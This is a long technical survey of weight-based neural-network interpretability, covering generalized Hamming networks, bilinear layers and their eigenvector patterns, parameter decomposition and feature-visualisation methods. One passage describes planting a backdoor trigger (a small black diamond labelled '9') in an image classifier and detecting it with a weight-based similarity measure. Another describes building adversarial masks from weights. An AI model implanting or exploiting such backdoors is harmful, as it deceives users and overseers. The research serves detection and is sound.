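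These descriptions come from looking at sample images, so Fan's own question about samples applies to them, namely whether they hold for new inputs. The algebra partly answers this. Replacing an image with its negative turns every pixel x into 1 − x, which reverses the sign of every signed pixel value and changes a unit's mean distance from h to 1 − h. A unit that matches a white stroke on black therefore mismatches the same stroke in black on white to exactly the same degree. Someone who had labelled the unit "stroke detector" would probably predict this wrongly.

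"Texton" is an even riskier label. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) compares several classifiers on 12 × 12 patches of texture. In telling bark from wood grain, a linear classifier was right 49.5% of the time, about chance, while a non-linear one (a support vector machine with a radial kernel) was right 98.5% of the time. On a second pair of textures, they scored 49.1% and 90.1%. The linear classifier does poorly because an affine unit's average response to many patches equals its response to the average patch, and averaging many patches of either texture blurs the light and dark parts into nearly plain grey. A single GHN unit can respond when the light and dark parts of a texture line up with its epitome, but it cannot detect the texture regardless of where those parts fall.

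### "The input matches this template"

Fan reads these numbers through fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For values in that range, the complement of the GHD,

1 − (a ⊕ b) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

is the degree to which a and b are equivalent. Fan interprets a unit's output as the degree of truth of the statement x ↔ d, "the input x matches the template d", averaged over the pixels. In his earlier paper, Fan could interpret stacked layers only as nested statements, in which the second layer compares its weights with the first layer's comparisons. The deep epitome replaces the nest with one direct comparison between pixels and a template, which is much easier to follow.

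Fan also shows in the earlier paper that the GHD between two averaged patterns equals the mean Hamming distance between the black-and-white patterns that were averaged. This suggests a way to read template entries between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.7 works like a stack of black-and-white templates, 70% of which have a white pixel at that position.

This interpretation fails outside this range. If an entry is 3 and the pixel is 1, the distance is −2 and the "degree of truth" is 3. According to Fan, the most influential weights take large positive or negative values, so the interpretation fails for the entries that matter most. His remedy, in an earlier paper, is to map every number to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(0.5 − a)). A black pixel (0) then counts as true to degree 0.38 and a white one (1) to degree 0.62, but a complete mismatch between black and white also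 has a degree of only 0.62. If the network applied this function between its layers, the layers would no longer merge.

Fan calls the comparison a fuzzy inference rule. A rule usually has a condition and a consequence, such as "if these pixels are white and those are black, then the feature is present". The statement x ↔ d has no consequence. The unit outputs a number, and nothing follows from it until a later layer uses it.

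The condition is also looser than it looks, because the unit averages over the pixels instead of requiring each one to match. Suppose a template of four pixels is white, white, black, black. The input white, white, white, black scores 0.75 although one pixel is wrong. An input with two right and two wrong pixels scores 0.5, and so does a uniform grey input that doesn't resemble the template at all. A cut-off such as "active above 0.7" would turn the comparison into a proper rule, but at the last MNIST layer its condition would be a sum of 1,587 terms, whereas the rules researchers write for language model features are meant to be short enough to check by eye.

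### Fuzziness is weight size under another name

Fan measures how undecided a value is by its distance from itself:

F(a) = a ⊕ a = 2a(1 − a)

This fuzziness peaks at 0.5 when a = 0.5, falls to 0 at a = 0 and a = 1, and is negative outside that range. In the three trained networks, Fan found that the average fuzziness of the epitomes generally fell during training, with fluctuations at some layers. He notes that this seems to accompany falling classification error, although the training does not directly minimise fuzziness, and concludes that prominent features correspond to weights with low fuzziness.

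One line of algebra shows what the measure tracks:

1 − 2F(a) = 1 − 4a + 4a² = (1 − 2a)²

The right-hand side is the square of the signed value, which is the weight the GHN effectively applies to a pixel. A weight with low fuzziness is therefore large by definition. Fan's conclusion about prominent features restates this definition, and the falling curves show that the average squared weight grew.

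A template does not necessarily become clearer when its weights grow. An entry of 0.2 has a signed value of 0.6 and a fuzziness of 0.32. Doubling the signed value changes the entry to −0.1 and its fuzziness to −0.22. If every entry of an epitome changes this way, its fuzziness drops sharply, but the pattern keeps its shape and the unit still ranks all images in the same order.

The curves for individual layers are even harder to interpret, because a layer's fuzziness can change without any change in what the stack computes. In the two-layer example of the previous section, the first-layer weights (0.2, 0.9) have an average fuzziness of 0.25. Rescaling the two layers in opposite directions turned those weights into (−0.1, 1.3) and lowered their average fuzziness to −0.5, but left the merged epitome unchanged.

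### How accurate can such a network be?

The epitome paper gives no accuracy for the three networks it depicts. The accuracies in the previous section, which Fan published earlier, are for other GHNs. Of these, the MNIST network had two convolution layers, with 16 and 64 filters. The CIFAR networks had three convolution layers, with 64, 256 and 256 filters, and used the double threshold.

Any estimate of what the depicted networks could achieve depends on the fully connected layers. If these have no activation functions either, the whole classifier is affine and, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, cannot represent curved boundaries between classes. One could then merge the remaining layers too and obtain a single template for each class.

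Classifiers of this kind do fairly well on digits and badly on photographs. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* gives error rates for a linear classifier on raw pixels of 8.19% on MNIST and 59.70% on CIFAR-10. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested a closer match to Fan's networks in *Kervolutional Neural Networks*. They removed all the activation functions from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and replaced max pooling with average pooling. The resulting network reached 92.22% accuracy on MNIST, which rose to 99.11% when they also replaced the convolutions with non-linear operations. In a similar experiment on another network, *Rewrite the Stars* (2024) found that accuracy fell from 66.2% to 32.4% without activation functions. When the network multiplied features together instead of adding them, removing the activation functions lowered accuracy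 by only 1.2%.

Now suppose that the fully connected layers do contain ReLUs. The convolution stack is still affine, and so is the first fully connected layer up to its ReLU, so the two merge. The result can compute nothing that a fully connected ReLU network could not compute directly from the pixels. The 2014 dictionary-learning paper quotes results from 2011 for a network of that type with three hidden layers, which allow a comparison:

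| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on raw pixels | 91.8% | 40.3% |
| LeNet-5 without activations, with average pooling | 92.2% | not given |
| Fully connected, with ReLUs | 98.6% | 49.1% |
| Fan's earlier GHNs | 99.0% | 89.3% |

Better training would raise the fully connected network's 49.1%, and a convolution stack could help training find a better solution. But the earlier CIFAR-10 network's 89.3% is so much higher that it very probably had something non-linear among its convolution layers, perhaps the double threshold or max pooling. The MNIST network did equally well with the threshold off, and no linear classifier in the table comes close to 99%, so some non-linear step must have remained there too. It may have been max pooling or the logistic function, which Fan writes that networks often use to limit their neurons' outputs.

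So his statement that GHNs lose almost no accuracy on CIFAR without ReLUs is unlikely to hold for networks that also use average pooling. If the depicted networks are affine throughout, their epitomes belong to weak classifiers. If they have ReLUs in the fully connected layers, the epitomes leave out the network's only nonlinear part and most of its weights. Two strides of 2 on a padded MNIST image would leave feature maps of 7 × 7 pixels, and the first fully connected layer would then have 6.4 million weights, compared with about 130,000 in the three convolution layers together.

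### Reviews and later use

The three NIPS reviewers of Fan's earlier paper disagreed sharply. One called it a "clear rejection" with no major technical contribution or novelty, and listed its typos. Another thought it beautiful and kept the same scores after reading Fan's reply. The third found the experiments convincing but would have preferred a more comprehensive evaluation, both theoretical and practical. This reviewer also concluded from the experiments that GHNs do not necessarily need max pooling. None of the three asked how a network with neither max pooling nor thresholds could reach the accuracies in the paper.

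The gains from the bias rule on other tasks were mixed. In classifying film reviews, Fan's network learned faster than an ordinary one, but both ended at about 74%. In reconstructing digits, its error was about 28% lower than the baseline's. However, Fan trained his network to minimise that error directly, while the original method optimises a different quantity, so the bias rule may not account for all of the improvement.

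The epitome paper seems to have no public reviews. Later researchers appear to have used the generalized Hamming distance (GHD) rather than the pictures. For example, *Deep Fuzzy Hashing Network for Efficient Image Retrieval* uses the GHD in its convolutional and fully connected layers to learn short binary codes for finding similar images.

Fan also did not test whether people can use the pictures. In a simple test, a person would look at an epitome and two new images and say which image the unit matches better. When the merger is exact, the epitome and its counts are enough to determine the correct answer, but the printed picture leaves out the counts, and a person would have to weigh more than a thousand entries by eye.

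## Patterns computed from weights when inputs interact

A stack of GHN layers cannot detect "exactly one of these two pixels is white", because each layer only adds up weighted inputs and never multiplies one input by another. A bilinear layer does multiply them. It applies two weight matrices, W and V, to the same input x and multiplies the two results entry by entry (⊙):

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Many language models use gated linear units, which pass one of the two results through an activation function before multiplying them. The bilinear layer omits that function, so its output is a polynomial in the inputs whose coefficients can be calculated from the weights. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) turned these coefficients into patterns that a person can look at.

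### From an output direction to a set of patterns

A single unit whose row in W is w and whose row in V is r has output (w·x)(r·x). Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of inputs, and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is wᵢrⱼ. These coefficients form a square table called the interaction matrix.

Usually one wants to explain a combination of units, such as a classifier's score for the digit 5. That score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and the list of weights, u, is called the output direction. Adding up the units' interaction matrices with the same weights gives a single matrix Q, and the score is

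xᵀQx = Σ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Part of Q is redundant. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, only the sum of Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average makes the matrix symmetric and changes nothing else. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each comes with a real number λ, its eigenvalue. Written in terms of these, the score is

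Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern of the same shape as the layer's input. The score is the sum of the input's squared overlaps with these patterns, each multiplied by the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with positive eigenvalues can only raise the score, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it. The formula is exact for every input when all the terms are included.

The unit that computes x₁x₂ is the simplest example. It has w = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), so its interaction matrix has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Averaging puts ½ in both off-diagonal places. The symmetric matrix turns (1, 1) into (½, ½) and (1, −1) into (−½, ½), so these are the directions of the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. Scaling them to length 1 gives

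x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For the inputs 3 and 2, the right-hand side is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Even this unit needs two patterns. Someone who saw only the first pattern would expect the input (1, 0) to give ¼, but the second subtracts ¼, so the unit outputs 0.

Appending a constant 1 to the input brings biases into the same scheme, because products with that entry supply the linear and constant terms.

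### A pattern or its negative, but not both

If both rows are (1, −1), the unit outputs (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 for the pixel values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). One bilinear unit can therefore detect when exactly one of the two pixels is white. Its output is the square of the output of the edge filter from the background section, so it responds equally to edges from white to black and from black to white.

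Pearce and colleagues draw the positive entries of an eigenvector in blue and the negative ones in red. An input that covers only one colour's area has a large overlap with the eigenvector, positive for blue and negative for red, and squaring makes it positive in both cases. If an input covers both areas, the two contributions cancel before the squaring, and the response is weak. Swapping the colours makes no difference, since v and −v have the same squared overlap. Blue and red therefore can't be read as "should be white" and "should be black", which is roughly how one reads a GHN template.

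### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each classifier has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer with an output direction for each class. The embedding weights convert the eigenvectors back into pictures.

For digits, the strongest positive eigenvector usually showed a stroke typical of the digit or a prototype of the whole digit. For clothing, it worked as a local edge detector, responding for example to the gap between trouser legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large. The first two positive eigenvectors responded to the top stroke of the 5 at different positions, and the next two to its lower part. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally matched features that suggest a different digit, such as an upward curve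 at the top right.

A reader who relies on a single picture can still make a wrong prediction. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that the three images that most activated the first positive pattern for "1" were all 4s. They expect the first negative pattern, which responds to a horizontal line in the middle, to cancel this effect. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The classifier got it right because the negative patterns suppressed 5 the least, which a reader could not have predicted from the top positive pictures alone.

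However, a few patterns are enough to keep accuracy nearly unchanged. Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by as little as 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. In the earlier paper, the loss was less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit. The top eigenvectors were also stable between training runs of the same network, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

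Overfitting is visible in the pictures of the eigenvectors. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors have large weights on isolated pixels near the border, where the training digits are rarely white. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed these pixels, while dropout and blurring, shifting or rotating the images did not. In the earlier paper, noise raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Combining it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the cleanest pictures but returned accuracy to its original level, so two networks can be equally accurate while only one has readable patterns.

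### A hidden rule and a set of attacks

A stricter test is to recover a rule that someone else has chosen. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a puzzle in which solvers had to work out the rule by which a network labelled MNIST digits "true" or "false". The rule was to label an image "true" if it was similar to a particular picture of a 1, or to that picture with black and white exchanged. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it with a combination of methods, using the dataset and a hint.

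Pearce and colleagues could not analyse the original network because it was not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They took "true minus false" as the output direction and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. Squaring the input's overlap with this eigenvector removes the sign, which accounts for the exchange of black and white. Two weaker patterns seemed to reflect overfitting, and stronger regularisation removed them. The network also needed biases to learn the threshold between the two labels.

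This is a clear success, but the task suits the method unusually well because one squared overlap expresses exactly the condition "similar to a picture or to its negative". A rule that combined many conditions would spread over many eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns to construct attacks without running the network. They wanted a mask that, when added to any digit, would make the classifier label it a 3. Because the eigenvectors of different digits overlap, adding a "3" pattern would also activate others. They therefore calculated a mask that overlaps with one chosen eigenvector but not with the rest of a selected set. The result does not look like a 3. As predicted from the weights, masks made from the top three eigenvectors lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and made the classifier misread more images as 3s. For a network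 trained without noise, masks that changed only the rarely used border pixels also worked.

### Language models

A layer deep inside a language model has no natural output directions like the ten in a digit classifier, so Pearce and colleagues used directions from SAE features. The interaction matrix for each direction is still computed from the weights, but the choice of directions depends on the SAE's training data.

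The main example comes from a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature responds to words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. It depends on two groups of input features. One marks a negation, and the other makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Neither group activates the output feature much alone, but together they activate it strongly, so the layer turns an expected "bad" into "good".

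The matrix has two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the circuit closely resembles the x₁x₂ unit. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector contributes more. These two eigenvectors alone predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

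They also tested features more broadly in this model and two others, with 162 and 335 million parameters. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These correlations were measured only on inputs where the feature is active, and they are generally lower on other inputs. A correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, whereas the full formula is exact.

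The result depends heavily on how long the SAE is trained. Training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. With the shorter training, the same layer would have seemed much harder to interpret.

A singular value decomposition of the whole table of coefficients can find the most important output directions without starting from output features. In an MNIST classifier, the first direction set 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical stroke, apart from digits dominated by a horizontal one, mainly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

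### The price of a readable layer

The method works only on networks whose architecture was chosen to suit it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls such an architecture an unconventional design choice and instead approximates ordinary layers with polynomials.

Bilinear layers appear to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared them with SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer, in a small language model. SwiGLU reached the same loss with 6% less training data, but the two performed about equally when trained for the same amount of time. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers by gradually making its activation function linear during 400 million tokens of further training. This raised its loss by about 0.05, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

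Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, also replaced attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, with a polynomial version. At about 500 million parameters, the model needed roughly 4% more data to reach the same loss. Smaller versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for standard attention. His overall estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) treats the remaining gap as a bigger problem and proposes an activation function that matches the usual ones while keeping the readable patterns.

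### Stacking bilinear layers

Deeper networks are harder to interpret. A second bilinear layer multiplies quantities that are already products, so its output is a polynomial of degree 4, and L layers give a degree of up to 2ᴸ. For an image of 784 pixels, the table of coefficients for one output has about 615,000 entries at degree 2 and 378 billion at degree 4. The deep epitome is the purely affine case, where the degree stays at 1.

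Pearce, Dooms and Rigg avoided writing out the large table by working backwards. They found the eigenvectors of the last layer, then used each as an output direction for the layer before. The result is a tree of patterns that grows exponentially with depth. In a network with 300 dimensions, two layers allow 90,000 first-layer patterns per digit. They consider the tree unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

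They did find some order in a two-layer digit classifier, where each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative pattern in the second layer. For a 6, the positive pattern responded to sharp strokes specific to that digit, while the negative one also responded to vague shapes like a 6. They suggest this helps the network reject digits that merely resemble a 6, but did not test this.

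Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, devised a more compact method for such stacks. It finds the directions in each layer that matter for the network as a whole and discards the others. They used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and compared their networks with ordinary ReLU networks:

| Accuracy on SVHN | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
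|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%. In the three-layer bilinear network, Dooms and colleagues could discard about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They then traced the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels and obtained clear pictures of digits.

This tracing was possible because the first two layers were nearly linear. About 90% of their interactions, measured by size, were products with the appended constant, which are linear terms. The pictures leave out the other interactions. The two additional layers raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over a single layer, so the network gained little from the depth that makes networks hard to read. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain interactions across several layers that will be harder to interpret.

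Polynomial networks can also be compared without drawing any patterns. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the weights to calculate a score for how similar two networks' outputs are, averaged over inputs from a bell-curve distribution. The score is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, though their weights may look quite different.

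They used this to detect a backdoor. During training on SVHN, they added a small black diamond to some images and labelled those images "9". The trained network classified 96% of images with the diamond as "9" and still classified 81% of clean test images correctly. They then calculated how sharply each measure of similarity separated the versions of the network before and after the backdoor. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09. Their measure gave 0.24, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger.

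The measure needs an earlier version of the network for comparison. A changed score shows that the network's behaviour has changed and which output is affected, but it does not show what the trigger looks like and cannot be used to predict the response to a given image. The largest network that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested was a two-layer language model, and they say their method does not apply to most state-of-the-art architectures.

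### Splitting the neurons of ordinary models

In an ordinary network, the activation functions prevent this algebra, but individual weight vectors can still be interpreted to some extent. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits single neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it into separate patterns without running either model.

Like Liu and Deng, they use a weight vector to score every word in the vocabulary. If a neuron represents only one concept, a few words usually score far higher than the rest. Most neurons mix several concepts, so a program rotates the weight vector until a few words stand out, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then excludes those words and repeats the search, 50 times for each vector.

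To test the patterns, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write new text, some that fitted the description and some that did not. A pattern passed if the neuron responded more strongly to the fitting text. This is close to the prediction test because the text was new. Between 46% and 71% of the patterns passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17% to 25% by chance.

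These descriptions are better than the alternatives, but in the worst layer more than half fail a fairly lenient test. They also depend partly on inputs. The search uses none, but the language model that wrote the descriptions saw passages that activated the pattern as well as the pattern's top words. Avrahamy and colleagues examined 100 neurons in each of two layers per model, and their method reveals little about how the neurons work together.

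### Decomposing all the parameters

A more ambitious approach splits the weights of an entire ordinary network into simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method required too much compute for anything but toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, responds to one direction in the activations and produces output along one direction. The pieces of a matrix add up to approximately the original matrix.

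A second, small network learns to predict each piece's importance for a given input on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the program shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty pushes the importance values towards 0. The random amounts matter because two pieces may cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so the method must count both as important.

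This method worked on toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). Besides trying random reductions, the program also searches for the combination of reductions that does the most damage. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 important at each position in a text.

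The number of pieces in use seems to depend on the model rather than the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). With transcoders, a relative of the SAE, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

But the important pieces do not reproduce the model very well. The last column below gives the share of the original training after which the model itself was equally good:

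| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Deliberate attacks do far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful reductions, the output still somewhat resembled the original, but after 160 steps it had practically no resemblance. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable. Even so, someone who knows only the important pieces cannot be sure how the model behaves when the others change.

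One of their case studies shows how a short explanation can mislead. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A set of 14 pieces predicts the bracket correctly if everything else is switched off, but fails completely under adversarial reductions. The adversarial method selected 162 pieces for predicting the same bracket directly after "u". Tests that switch off everything outside a chosen set can also hide what the model depends on. In the full model, removing the selected pieces that write the output of the second attention layer lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The same removal left the probability near 1 when everything was switched off except the pieces that the adversarial method had selected for the bracket after "v".

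Bushnaq and colleagues also used a piece to edit the model by hand. They chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". As they had predicted, the model now tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix. An adjustment trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, the trained adjustment disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

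The edit shows that the interpretation of this piece was good enough to predict the effect of changing it. However, finding the piece required running the model on a large amount of text, so this kind of parameter decomposition explains weights but still depends on data. Of the methods in this section, only the analysis of bilinear layers gives an exact result from the weights alone, and for language models even that analysis takes its output directions from an SAE.

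## Optimised images and dataset examples: how they are made and what they show

The exact patterns in the previous sections exist only for affine and bilinear layers. For an ordinary ReLU network, researchers usually rely on optimised images and dataset examples, which they can produce for nearly any network.

### Searching for the strongest response

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated the question of what a unit responds to as an optimisation problem:

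x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation, with the trained weights held fixed, and "arg max" stands for the input that makes it largest. ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a list of numbers. The limit ρ is necessary because one could otherwise raise the response forever by raising the contrast. Most later methods use a penalty instead, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write as

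x* = arg max [h(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is larger for images that look less natural by some measure, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The procedure of Erhan and colleagues starts with an image of random pixel values. The program computes the gradient, which is how much the activation would change, for each pixel, if that pixel changed slightly. It moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then rescales the image to the average length of a training image. It repeats these steps until the activation hardly rises.

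For the edge filter (1, −1), the gradient is (1, −1) at every input. Each step makes the left pixel lighter and the right one darker, and the search ends at a multiple of the filter. Erhan and colleagues point out that this is true of every first-layer unit. It is also true of a GHN without thresholds, where the image of a given length that best matches a deep epitome, in signed values, is a scaled copy of the epitome. So for affine units, an optimised image and a weight-derived summary contain the same pattern.

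With non-linear layers, the gradient depends on the input, so different starting images can lead to different results. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit in networks with three hidden layers, trained on digits or small patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. They also tested each optimised image on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. However, these networks were small, and the method worked less well on larger ones.

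### How each device changes the picture

On a deep image classifier, the plain search usually produces noise. *Feature Visualization* describes high-frequency patterns in the results, meaning that values jump from one pixel to the next, and attributes them partly to strides and pooling, which give the gradient a checkerboard structure. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a classifier go wrong. A noisy image still meets the stated objective, because the unit responds strongly to it. Researchers exclude such images because people can't learn much from them and they look nothing like the images the network normally processes. The methods used to exclude them also change how the resulting image looks.

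**Penalties on roughness.** In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. For the edge filter, let d be the difference between the two pixels and d² the penalty. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the program maximises d − d², which peaks at d = ½. The picture is a soft step from light grey (0.75) to dark grey (0.25), although the unit responds twice as strongly to a sharp edge from white to black. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such methods to get clearer pictures.

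**Random shifts.** The DeepDream work at Google, also from 2015, introduced small random shifts of the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive the shifts build up. Suppose a unit applies the edge filter to the third and fourth pixels of a row, and the program shifts the row by one pixel to the left, by one to the right, or not at all. Before any ReLU, the average response is

[(x₂ − x₃) + (x₃ − x₄) + (x₄ − x₅)] / 3 = (x₂ − x₅) / 3

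The third and fourth pixels cancel. The search turns the second pixel white and the fifth black, although neither affects the unit. It leaves the two pixels that do affect the unit at their random starting values.

**The choice of objective.** To picture a whole channel, the program raises the average response over all positions. For the edge filter with a ReLU and a row of eight pixels, one edge from white to black gives a total response of 1, but alternating white and black pixels give 4. The optimised image therefore consists of stripes, even though the filter detects single edges. DeepDream raises the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer. The gradient of a square is proportional to the activation, so the search mostly amplifies activations that are already strong. For the output layer, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising a class's raw score rather than its probability,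 because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

**Fourier parametrisation.** Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjusted these waves instead of the pixels, scaling them so that broad shapes could form as easily as fine detail. This affects which image the search reaches, but not which images are best. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it. The full method took 2,560 steps, each with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%. It also used the correlations between colours in the training images, so this "data-agnostic" method still depends slightly on data.

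*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used a learned image prior, a second network called a generator that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The program searches over those numbers, so it can only find images the generator can make. The results look almost real, but if a unit responds to a dog's ear and the image shows a whole dog, the rest of the dog may come from the generator. Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors for this reason.

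### Fixing the amount of detail

The 2017 recipe failed on newer classifiers, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them. Fel and colleagues compared the recipe's images for one such network with ImageNet photographs and found that the recipe's images had far more energy in the fine waves. Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) from its phase (where its peaks lie). It sets every magnitude to its ImageNet average and searches only over the phases, since people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing all the magnitudes also fixes the length of the image, so MACO is a stricter version of the 2009 constraint.

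Other networks classified the pictures correctly more often than those made with the Fourier recipe. When Fel and colleagues made images for the classes of a ResNet, six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of them to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. For images made for a standard vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%.

They also removed the devices one after another and measured the response of the class unit in FlexiViT, another vision transformer. FID measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, so a lower score means the images look more natural.

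| Version | Response | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with a mask that hides unimportant areas | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| Without the mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier recipe | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier recipe without random changes | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Random crops and noise made the images more natural but cut the response by more than half, so the readable picture is far from the unit's strongest input. Fel and colleagues add that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a faulty feature, such as one the network picked up by accident. In a simple case, a unit responds only to fine, even stripes, but MACO has to add all the other spatial frequencies to the unit's picture at their usual strength in natural images.

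### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for a synthetic image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of chosen real images. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 5 for the reference, and 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 for the synthetic image. The program pairs the values in order of size and adjusts the synthetic image to shrink the differences. This constrains how many strong responses there are, but not where they occur, and so discourages the repetition that maximisation produces.

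The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for an inner unit are the image patches that activate it most. These patches often share a background, such as grass around birds' beaks, so Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit.

To test recognisability they used CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. The figures are the shares of pictures for which CLIP's first guess was the right class:

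| Network | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

These images are much easier to read, but they are weaker evidence about the networks. A picture that copies the statistics of candle photographs will tend to look like a candle, whichever of those statistics the classifier relies on. The pictures of inner units are more informative. For the class "pineapple", the most relevant channels responded to groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs show pineapples with other fruit.

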